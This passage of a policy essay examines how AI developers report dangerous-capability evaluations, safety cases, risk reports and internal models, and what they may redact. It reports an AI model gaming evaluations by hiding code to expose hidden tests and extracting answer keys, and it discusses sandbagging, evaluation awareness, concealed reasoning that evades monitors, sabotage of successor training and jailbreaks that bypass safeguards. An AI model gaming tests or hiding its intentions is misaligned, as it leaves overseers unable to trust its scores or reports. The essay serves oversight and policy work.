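STREAM requires a list of the prompts, tools and software the testers gave the model, how many attempts they allowed it, and any extra training. For full credit, the developer must include enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the effort was adequate, including the limits on time or computing power. None of the three reports from 2025 did this in full.

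### How answers become a score

A scoring rule can hide progress. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the nonprofit SecureBio, tests whether a model can find the fault in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format with a single correct choice for each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio recommends a much harder format, in which the model must pick every correct choice. When SecureBio tested the two models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suspect that the easier format had reached its ceiling. OpenAI could hardly have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only after OpenAI's report came out.

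Open-ended answers also need a marker, and developers increasingly use another AI model for this. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which AI markers recognised answers from their own family of models and scored them more generously. STREAM therefore requires the developer to name the marker and disclose whether anyone compared its marks with those of human experts.

Cheating can change a score far more than any of this. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it hid code in its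 trial submissions to reveal the tests that would determine its score. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted cheating as success, the estimate passed 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

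The best rule depends on what the reader wants to know. If the worry is that a model could take over AI research, the strict rule is the most sensible starting point, because real research problems have no answer key to steal. That rule can still underrate a model that could have done the task honestly but found a quicker way. If the worry is that a model will break out of the limits its developer sets, its skill at getting around METR's rules is itself evidence of danger.

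A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour figure would have ranked Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and one who saw only the 270-hour figure would have thought that AI had made an enormous leap. METR still judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That judgement may well be right, but it rests mostly on evidence other than METR's own test.

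### What would have counted as danger

A score of 60% means little unless readers know how others score on the same test. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a moderate improvement. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison was a little unfair to the humans, who had taken a harder version of the virology test, but it gives a very different impression of the model.

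Earlier models are still a useful baseline because they show how fast a capability is growing. But if they are the only baseline, each model can look like a small step from the last, even after the series has passed the experts. Human baselines can also mislead, because "expert" could mean a virologist or a biology student, and a tired volunteer with ten minutes per question will set a low baseline. STREAM requires the developer to describe the participants, the time and resources they had and, for full credit, how the developer motivated them.

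Readers also need to know which result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer decided this before seeing the scores. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a developer tells an outside body in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would only mean that the model needed further tests. If the model then scores 58%, the developer can't be accused of changing the threshold to suit the result.

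None of the three reports from 2025 had a clear statement of this kind. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally and that Anthropic published a threshold for each test. But the reports did not explain clearly how several results would combine. If a model passes the threshold on four of twelve tests, a developer without a stated rule can decide afterwards whether four is a lot.

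Readers often can't check whether a test score crosses a threshold because the company's framework doesn't define the threshold in measurable terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined twelve frameworks and found that many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Whether staying below a threshold makes a model safe enough to release is a separate question that belongs in a safety case.

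### Results with and without safeguards

When a model scores low on hazardous questions, readers also need to know whether it could not answer or refused to. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the research group FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards. Results with safeguards estimate what someone can get from the product as sold. An attacker might get past the safeguards with a jailbreak, by further training or by stealing the model's weights, and results without safeguards estimate the harm the attacker could then do.

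The paper sets out four combinations:

- If the model has no dangerous capabilities and refuses dangerous requests, the developer can probably release it in any form, including with open weights.
- If the model has no dangerous capabilities but tends to comply, release may still be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next model.
- If the model is dangerous but refuses, the developer may be able to offer it through its own service, provided that it guards the weights and limits further training by customers.
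- If the model is dangerous and complies, the developer shouldn't release it at all until its safeguards improve.

How dangerous a model appears can depend heavily on which figures its developer publishes. Suppose testers ask a model 100 hazardous chemistry questions. It answers 62% correctly without safeguards, 3% with safeguards, and 55% after a jailbreak with the safeguards still in place.

A reader who saw only the 3% would probably think the model was harmless. A reader who saw only the 62% might think any customer could get dangerous advice from it, and call for a ban on a product that refuses almost every such request. The 55% alone would suggest that the safeguards were useless, although they stop nearly everyone who doesn't have the jailbreak. A reader who saw both the 3% and the 62% would conclude that the safeguards worked very well, because they cut the score by 59 points, but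 wouldn't know that they cut it by only 7 points against an attacker with the jailbreak.

Bowen and colleagues also recommend tests of how easily an attacker can get round the safeguards, and this example shows why those tests are essential for a dangerous model. The three figures together still leave gaps. The report should state how much effort the jailbreak took, because one that took an amateur an afternoon is far more worrying than one that took a team of specialists six weeks. It should also separate refusals from wrong answers. A model that refused 95 of 100 questions and got 3 of the other 5 right would score 3% because of its safeguards, but if it tried all 100 and got 97 wrong, the same score would have another cause, perhaps a fault in the test. If the developer's threshold was 60%, it couldn't claim that a jailbroken model with 55 correct answers out of 100 was safely below it,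 because the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 65%.

In early 2025, Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published and found that few reported results both with and without safeguards. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards, and mentioned that the model refused more often than its predecessors without giving a rate. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but published no matching results with safeguards. Meta's public account of its chemical and biological tests on Llama 3.1 was a single sentence reporting no meaningful help to malicious users. DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of its V3 model. The best example was OpenAI's report on o1, which compared the model with and without safeguards in detail. The review is now dated, but it shows what companies tended to leave out when disclosure was voluntary.

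Bowen and colleagues also ran a small experiment. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they tested the models' knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were bland enough for the models to answer. To test compliance, they rewrote some as open requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both showed strong chemistry knowledge, scoring 70% to 75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. A report on their knowledge alone would have missed this large difference. The exact rate for o1 deserves little weight, though, because 10% to 15% of 39 requests is only four to six answers.

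One objection is that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. If a model without safeguards can't help anybody make a weapon, whether it refuses hardly matters. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still helps people plan for later, more capable models. This is true, but it is a weak reason to require extensive jailbreak testing in a report on a harmless model. A reasonable compromise would be to require results without safeguards for every model, and the full set of results for any model that comes near a threshold.

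Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal a model's full ability. McCaslin and colleagues point out that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests. Training a model to stop refusing can apparently also make it less capable, and a developer should check for this before presenting the score without safeguards as the worst case.

### Who ran the test, and whether the model noticed

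When a developer says that an external organisation tested its model, readers need to know who designed the tests, what access the testers had, and who could stop them publishing. The arrangement could be anything from an unrestricted investigation to a contract under which the developer chose the tests. METR was unusually frank about the terms of its work on Sol. It tested the model under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. There was an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

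Under STREAM, a developer must also disclose how long its safety staff had to interpret the results before release, because some companies have allowed only hours or days. It must mention any important disagreement over what the results meant.

A more basic limit is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. METR noticed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in Sol. A model that recognises a test could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would with a real customer. It can't score above its real ability unless it cheats, so evaluation awareness casts little doubt on a high score achieved without cheating. But it makes low scores and signs of good behaviour weaker evidence, and developers rely on both when they report that a model stayed below a threshold.

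METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and that OpenAI caught the incidents and shared them with METR. This suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model seeking power. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR doubts that testing before release can settle the matter without deep access to a company's internal systems.

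A developer can still provide useful evidence by disclosing whether the testers read the model's written reasoning, how often that reasoning mentioned a test, and whether scores differed on those attempts. If a model did much worse when it mentioned being tested, readers would have good reason to distrust the overall score. Finding no such mentions would be only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. STREAM has no criterion for evaluation awareness, and the next edition should add one.

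### How published reports measure up

For each criterion, Reed and colleagues identified the best practice in any of the three 2025 reports. Combined, these practices at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. The best-documented tests in the o3 and Claude reports each met only 11 criteria at least partly, and no test in the Gemini report met more than five. Most of the gaps were therefore in one company's report but not another's. For example, the Gemini report gave confidence intervals for its virology results but no human baseline, while the other two reports gave a human baseline but no intervals.

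Those were among the most detailed company reports of their time, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was improving. Even the two 2026 evaluations discussed above, which come from outside testers, leave gaps.

| Item | Required by STREAM? | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI's first test of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Yes | Final version, plus a "railfree" one | Model name only |
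| Tasks | Yes, with a sample | Named set of software tasks | 32-step attack, with a fuller description in a separate paper |
| Elicitation | Yes | Names the software that ran the model | Token budget |
| Attempts and uncertainty | Yes | 95% intervals for two of three estimates | Ten attempts, with a range but no interval for the success rate |
| Baseline | Yes | Human working time | Estimated human time and other models |
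| Scoring rule | Yes | Three rules, with a result for each | Steps completed and full successes |
| Result that would cross a threshold | Yes, and whether fixed beforehand | Names a threshold but no crossing score | No threshold judged |
| Effect of safeguards | Results under different conditions, or a statement that there are none | No comparison | Not given |
| Who ran the test | Partly | Explains the agreement and OpenAI's review | AISI itself |
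| Evaluation awareness | No | Observed, without a rate | Not given |

By the same standard, OpenAI's announcements about GPT-6 Astra do fairly well on tasks and baselines, but they give no figure for all the safeguards combined. That omission matters more because OpenAI had accepted that Astra was Critical, so readers had less reason to question whether the company had missed a dangerous capability.

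### Objections to publishing this much

Developers can fairly object that some of these details, such as a working jailbreak or a precise method for drawing out weapons knowledge, would help attackers and shouldn't appear in a public report. But an attacker learns nothing useful from the number of attempts, the confidence interval, the version tested or the experts' average score. McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. The developer then isn't marked down for the omission. Readers have to trust the independent body, but that is better than trusting the developer alone.

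Publishing a test's questions can also make it less reliable, because later models may learn the answers in training and score well without being more capable, as OpenAI feared with Astra. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one sample question carries much less risk than publishing the whole test. A developer could reduce the risk further by writing an extra question of the same kind, publishing that one, and leaving it out of the score.

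A more serious objection is that standards freeze methods. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto, says that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation and urges lawmakers to keep any thresholds adaptable. A fixed method would age quickly in cyber testing. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). AISI also expects simulated networks without defenders to become too easy to distinguish between the best models. A law that required testing on The Last Ones, one such network, might be obsolete within a year or two.

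A reporting standard avoids most of this problem, because a developer can invent a new test every month and still report its scoring rule and number of attempts. Only the requirement to fix the threshold result in advance significantly constrains a developer's judgement. Reed and colleagues would let developers set indicative results and revise them as they learn more. That seems right, as long as the developer publishes the old threshold result beside the new one, so that readers can see whether it changed after the scores came in.

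## What a public safety case or risk report should contain

Showing that a model is safe enough to use takes an argument as well as good evaluation results, and the argument can be wrong even when every result is correct. AI companies have begun to write safety cases, which contain this argument, and risk reports, which need not conclude that the model is safe.

### A small safety case, worked through

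A safety case might defend the claim that "this model cannot materially help a novice build a biological weapon". Before anybody can test this, the developer has to define a novice and decide how much help is material. A developer could start from Anthropic's policy, whose lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The developer also has to specify which version of the model the case covers, through which product, and for how long.

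Under the claim come sub-claims, which together should be enough to establish it, and evidence for each. Assumptions are things the developer relies on but hasn't shown. Doubts are the reasons it knows of why the case might be wrong. In this example, all the details and figures are invented:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not significantly raise a novice's chance of building a biological weapon |
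| Scope | The version now on sale, used through the company's own app, for the next six months |
| Sub-claim A | Novices fail mainly because they lack practical laboratory skill |
| Evidence for A | Interviews with specialists and studies of past attempts |
| Sub-claim B | The model does not supply that skill |
| Evidence for B | In a trial with a harmless laboratory task, 5 of 40 novices succeeded with the model, and 4 of 40 with only a web search |
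| Assumptions | The harmless task is a fair substitute for the dangerous one; the trial gave novices everything that customers get |
| Doubts | The trial was small |

If novices fail for lack of practical skill, and the model doesn't teach it, the model can't help them much. The doubt about the trial is serious, though, because the results can't rule out that the model raises a novice's chance of success from 10% to 26%. The success rate was 2.5 percentage points higher among the model's users, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 11 points lower to 16 points higher. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the upper limit would fall to about 7 points. A developer with only the small trial should either run a bigger one or make a weaker claim.

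Suppose the company then adds a feature that lets customers film their work while the model points out mistakes. Every figure in the case is still accurate, but the novices in the trial could only type, so sub-claim B describes a product the company no longer sells. Sub-claim A used to be reassuring but is now a reason for concern, because if practical skill was the main obstacle, the new feature may remove it. The conclusion no longer has any basis, because one of the assumptions behind it is false.

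### When an assumption failed at Anthropic

Something similar happened to Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026. Anthropic relies on classifiers to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company disclosed in its next report, in August, that the classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms outside contractors use to rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

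One of Anthropic's models later searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which people deliberately attacked a model. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but said the gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

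The classifiers may have been as hard to defeat as Anthropic believed, but Anthropic wrongly assumed that they were always on. The February report did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so even a careful outside reader had little chance of finding the gap. A requirement to state what share of traffic the classifiers covered, for each way of reaching the model, might have exposed the gap, because Anthropic would have had to measure that coverage.

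### Inability, safeguards and disposition

The evidence a developer should publish depends on why it thinks the model won't cause harm. It might argue that the model can't cause harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model isn't disposed to try.

A developer that argues its model is unable to cause serious harm should publish capability results that outsiders can check, especially results from tests without safeguards, and show the gap between the model's score and a dangerous one. This argument becomes harder to make as models improve. In August, Anthropic reported on an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

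An argument from inability also depends on how the developer words its threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have come close to admitting that its models had crossed the threshold. Here too, a public report should give the old threshold beside the new one, and the developer should apply both.

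A developer making an argument from safeguards accepts that the model could help attackers but claims that the safeguards would prevent this. Anthropic's policy calls for a strong case that attackers would find it difficult to bypass the safeguards reliably and for long, along with precautions against theft of the model's weights. Readers need to know how often the safeguards fail, how much effort it took to beat them, where they run, and which users are exempt. The developer can publish all of this without explaining how the classifiers work.

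An argument from disposition is that the model wouldn't do harm even if it could. This argument is weak against a determined human attacker, who may be able to jailbreak or retrain the model. It matters most for sabotage, in which a model damages its developer's work on its own initiative, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The evidence includes the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, and any flaws in its training that might have taught it to hide what it was doing. This kind of evidence is the hardest to interpret because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and may lead it to behave differently.

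Anthropic's August report makes an argument of this type, which Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour widely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. It breaks each part down in the same way:

expected harm = probability that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause × share of that harm that nothing prevents

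The formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on the estimates that go into it. Many of these rest on the claim that the models lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning they can't do much complicated reasoning or scheming without leaving visible traces. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and that monitoring would miss 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.2% of the total possible. If models can hide their reasoning, both figures are too low, because the tests would have missed the misalignment and the monitors would miss its effects. If the true figures were 10% and 80%, the expected harm would be 8% of the total, 40 times as much.

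Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but doubts that the company would notice every problem. Models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one of Anthropic's evaluations, and Anthropic didn't find out until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

### Should the law require an argument or the evidence?

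Some AI safety researchers think that public disclosure should centre on risk reports and not on safety cases. They argue as follows:

1. Companies are unlikely to write safety cases that hold up against the worst risks, so outsiders will learn more from the evidence than from the company's argument.
2. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it, and may stop looking for reasons to doubt it.
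3. A company that can't make a good case will probably go ahead anyway, which puts pressure on the authors to make a weak case look strong.
4. Experts disagree widely about the danger of powerful AI. A reader who rejects the company's assumptions can do little with its conclusion, but can still use its evidence.
5. Companies' safety policies are weak and vague, so proof that a company complied with its own policy doesn't settle much.

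One view is that a company should publish all the significant evidence about present and near-future risk, including incidents, mistakes, and the views of relevant employees, and discuss the biggest problems with its own practices. On this view, the report doesn't have to state a level of risk, provided it gives readers what they need to make their own estimate.

The best argument for safety cases is that they set a standard the developer can fail. Evidence about new models is often sparse, and the company decides how hard to look for more. A company that had never tested its model for sabotage could truthfully write in a risk report that it had found no evidence of sabotage. In a safety case, the argument would be incomplete without that test, and the company would have to supply the missing evidence or admit that it couldn't show the model was safe. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of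 proof on the developer for both developing and deploying a system.

Those who prefer risk reports agree about the burden of proof, but they doubt that "the developer failed to prove its model safe" would move anyone to act, and they expect that a focus on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones. They still want a developer to say when it can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety. They would also accept a safety case as part of a risk report, where outsiders could criticise it.

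Anthropic's own documents have moved from arguing that risk is low towards assessing the risk. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its models did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, and it introduced its later report on Claude Opus 4.6 as an argument that this model posed no such risk either. By contrast, it described its February 2026 Risk Report as evaluating "the degree to which" its systems posed catastrophic risks, and in April it set out to examine "whether" Mythos Preview posed a significant risk.

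The February report was worded neutrally, but METR (2026) decided that its section on automated research did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had access to some non-public material for its review. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

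METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field. Someone who read only the conclusion would not know that the report had reached what METR considered the right answer for inadequate reasons.

This episode gives some support to each side. METR could find the argument inadequate only because Anthropic had committed to a definite conclusion, which a collection of evidence alone would not have contained. But Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6, so failing the standard didn't prevent the release. The most useful law would require a risk report that includes an explicit argument and states plainly, for each risk, whether the developer can make a strong case that the risk is acceptably low. Readers could then at least see a bad case, and those who rejected it would still have the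 evidence.

### What companies have published

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to this. The company's policy requires each report to describe the threats considered, the evidence on each model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report and review any decisions since then to start using risky models internally. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its rivals pose similar dangers, it must compare itself with them. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic oversight body, must approve the report.

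The August report ran to 186 pages and disclosed embarrassing facts that Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Zvi had been sceptical of the exercise but changed his mind because of how much the company revealed. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which it later attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

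The August report still has significant gaps. It leaves cyberattack out of its core threats, which Zvi rightly finds odd, given how good Anthropic's recent models are at finding software flaws. The trust also didn't request an outside review of the report. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions. According to Anthropic, the trust has been able to request a review in other cases since April.

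Anthropic asked its own model, Mythos 5, to review the section on misalignment, which took it 24 minutes with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the model judged the section largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record supported. The review also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A Claude model can hardly count as an independent reviewer of Claude models, but without this review the public would not have known about the disagreement.

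OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

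OpenAI's proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations, and incident investigations. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the recommendations include penalising models that exploit flaws in their training tasks, tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

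Giving each reviewer a veto is a good idea because a safety case that fails review could then stop work from going ahead. But the reviewers would all work for the company, and the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. The guidelines also consist largely of good practices, so a developer could follow all of them without giving readers an argument about how much risk remained.

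*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. The public would benefit more if OpenAI published the cases, even in shortened form.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. For the levels that concern AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve the company's response. As with OpenAI's reviews, outsiders can't judge the reasoning unless the company shares it.

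### Models that never leave the company

A public report tied to release misses the models that a company keeps for internal use. The clearest example is Anthropic's Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release and had not put through its full set of pre-release tests. Zvi notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A release normally triggers both the testing and the report, so a company may know less about the model it relies on most than about the models it releases.

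SB 53 covers internal models through confidential summaries, and companies' own policies vary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, applies to models the company has released and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed. Its regular reports must also cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic's policy is much better than OpenAI's, but the 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, which could be weeks after staff began using the model.

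Charnock and colleagues divide what developers should disclose about internal models into four categories:

| Category | What to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the model differs from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; its share of the company's internal computing | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps and estimate how quickly AI is automating research | Rivals learn about research plans; difficult tests are expensive to run |
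| Usage | Its tasks; how long it works without human direction; how much of its work people review | Shows where an error or sabotage could do the most damage | Reveals working methods; admitting to little oversight attracts criticism |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and restrictions; attempts to fool the monitors; results of misalignment tests | Outsiders can find weaknesses and judge whether the protection matches the danger | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details |
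| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to incidents | Shows whether the company has planned for insiders and dangerous uses | Companies may avoid examining themselves closely, or use a rival's weaker rules to excuse their own |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. For instance, a company could tell regulators at once which family a new model belongs to and tell the public after a short delay. They also say that training methods that shape a model's behaviour are usually safe to describe, but the monitors that catch violations may not be. The risk of embarrassment is harder to manage, because a company with weak oversight will look bad however it summarises its practices. That is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, since the companies with the worst practices benefit most from not disclosing them.

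For developers who can't disclose everything, the paper prioritises four items: which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how the internal model's abilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards the internal model has, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The proportion is especially valuable because readers can track it across reports. The developer should also explain what the review involves, since the figure could otherwise include changes that an expert only glanced at.

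Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. They discuss a proposal to define a significant change as one that invalidates the last safety case, with longer reports for bigger changes. A developer whose risks had hardly changed could then mostly reaffirm its previous case. They admit that significant changes might be frequent, which could lead a company to rush its reports.

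OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed another trigger, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a capability threshold, set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This would cover internal models, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

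A fixed reporting schedule is harder to manipulate than a trigger based on measured capabilities, but it can leave a dangerous model unreported for months. A law should therefore combine scheduled reports with reports triggered by events. It could require a full public report every six months, and a short update within 30 days of the first internal use of any model that invalidates an assumption in the last report. The 30 days should start at first use so that a company can't gain time by delaying its assessment.

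### Proposed contents of a compulsory public report

| Item | Why it belongs in the report |
|---|---|
| 1. Models and dates covered, including internal models | Readers need to know which systems the conclusions apply to |
| 2. Level of each risk, and whether the developer can make a strong case that it is acceptable | A definite conclusion gives outsiders something they can show to be wrong |
| 3. Threats considered and threats left out, with reasons | Omissions are otherwise easy to miss, as with cyberattack in Anthropic's August report |
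| 4. The argument for each conclusion, stating whether it rests on inability, safeguards or disposition | Each needs different evidence |
| 5. Capability results, in checkable form, with old and new thresholds | A developer could otherwise stay below a threshold by rewriting it |
| 6. Safeguard failure rates, and the share of traffic covered for each way of reaching the model | A strong classifier does nothing where it is switched off |
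| 7. Evidence about the model's disposition, including flaws in its training | Good behaviour in tests means less if training taught the model to hide bad behaviour |
| 8. Internal use, including the four priority items from Charnock and colleagues | No customer or outside researcher can observe it |
| 9. Assumptions, how the developer checks each one, and what would change its mind | One false assumption can undo the whole case |
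| 10. Evidence against the conclusion, and serious disagreement among staff | Authors who must report it have less freedom to overstate safety |
| 11. Incidents and near misses since the last report | They test the developer's claims under real conditions |
| 12. Corrections to earlier reports | Readers may still be relying on the old estimate |
| 13. Outside reviews, and a list of redactions with reasons | Readers can see who checked the report and where they have to take it on trust |
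| 14. The decision to proceed, its expected benefits, and who approved it | Somebody should answer for accepting the risk that remains |

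## What may be withheld, and how the rest is checked

A developer required to publish everything in the table above would still have good reason to redact some of it, that is, to remove passages from the public version. A redaction can keep dangerous information from an attacker, but it can also hide a fact that would have changed a reader's mind, and people who see only the public version can't tell which it has done.

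### Grounds for redaction

California's SB 53 lets a developer remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the material itself, and keep the full text for five years. Embarrassment isn't a ground for redaction, but a company can often cite one of the permitted grounds instead, so it helps to ask whom publication would hurt.

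A developer could reasonably publish the names of the pathogens in its biological weapons tests and the model's overall score, but withhold the score on each pathogen. The developer would cite public safety as a reason to withhold the names too, but the names alone give an attacker little, because governments already publish lists of dangerous pathogens. Experts could also use the names to notice that an important pathogen was missing. The individual scores are more sensitive, since they would show an attacker where the model helps most.

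A working jailbreak is dangerous to publish until the developer has fixed it, because anybody could copy it. But a jailbreak success rate shows an attacker only that some attempts get through, which the attacker could find out by trying. The developer has the most to lose from publishing the rate, because customers may prefer a rival with a lower one, and SB 53 doesn't protect it from that loss. OpenAI published a figure of this kind for Astra.

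Developers have a stronger case for withholding the name of a training method. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner tries to keep from them. If a developer names an unpublished method, its rivals learn that the method is worth trying. Readers rarely need the name, but they may need to know what the method did to the model. For example, if training penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, it may have learned to hide them, and their absence from its written reasoning would be much less reassuring. The developer can disclose that effect and black out the name.

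Suppose a model tampered with its own test in 3 runs out of 100. Publishing this would hurt the developer's reputation but probably harm no one else, so no ground for withholding in SB 53 obviously covers it. The developer might still claim trade secrecy. Trade-secret law can protect knowledge of what doesn't work, because a rival would otherwise have to spend money finding out, and a failed safety technique might qualify. That could justify withholding the technique, but not the fact that the model tampered with the test.

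National security redactions are the hardest for outsiders to assess. People who know enough about nuclear weapons to judge whether a test result is sensitive are often legally barred from discussing it, and the developer may be too.

The bigger weakness in California's rule is that a developer can avoid it by writing less. Developers must explain what they remove from a document, but SB 53 requires only summaries of a model's risk assessments, and on a plain reading, leaving a result out of a summary isn't a redaction. A company that blacks out two pages of a 186-page document has to justify doing so, but it could avoid that duty by publishing only a two-page summary. A fixed list of contents would solve much of this problem, because readers could see which items were missing.

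The EU Code of Practice also lets developers redact sensitive commercial information from their public summaries. That category is probably broader than trade secrets, since it could include a bad test result that might put off customers. However, the AI Office has the full Model Report, so officials can see what the public summary left out, whereas in California the developer keeps the full text.

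### Who can challenge a redaction

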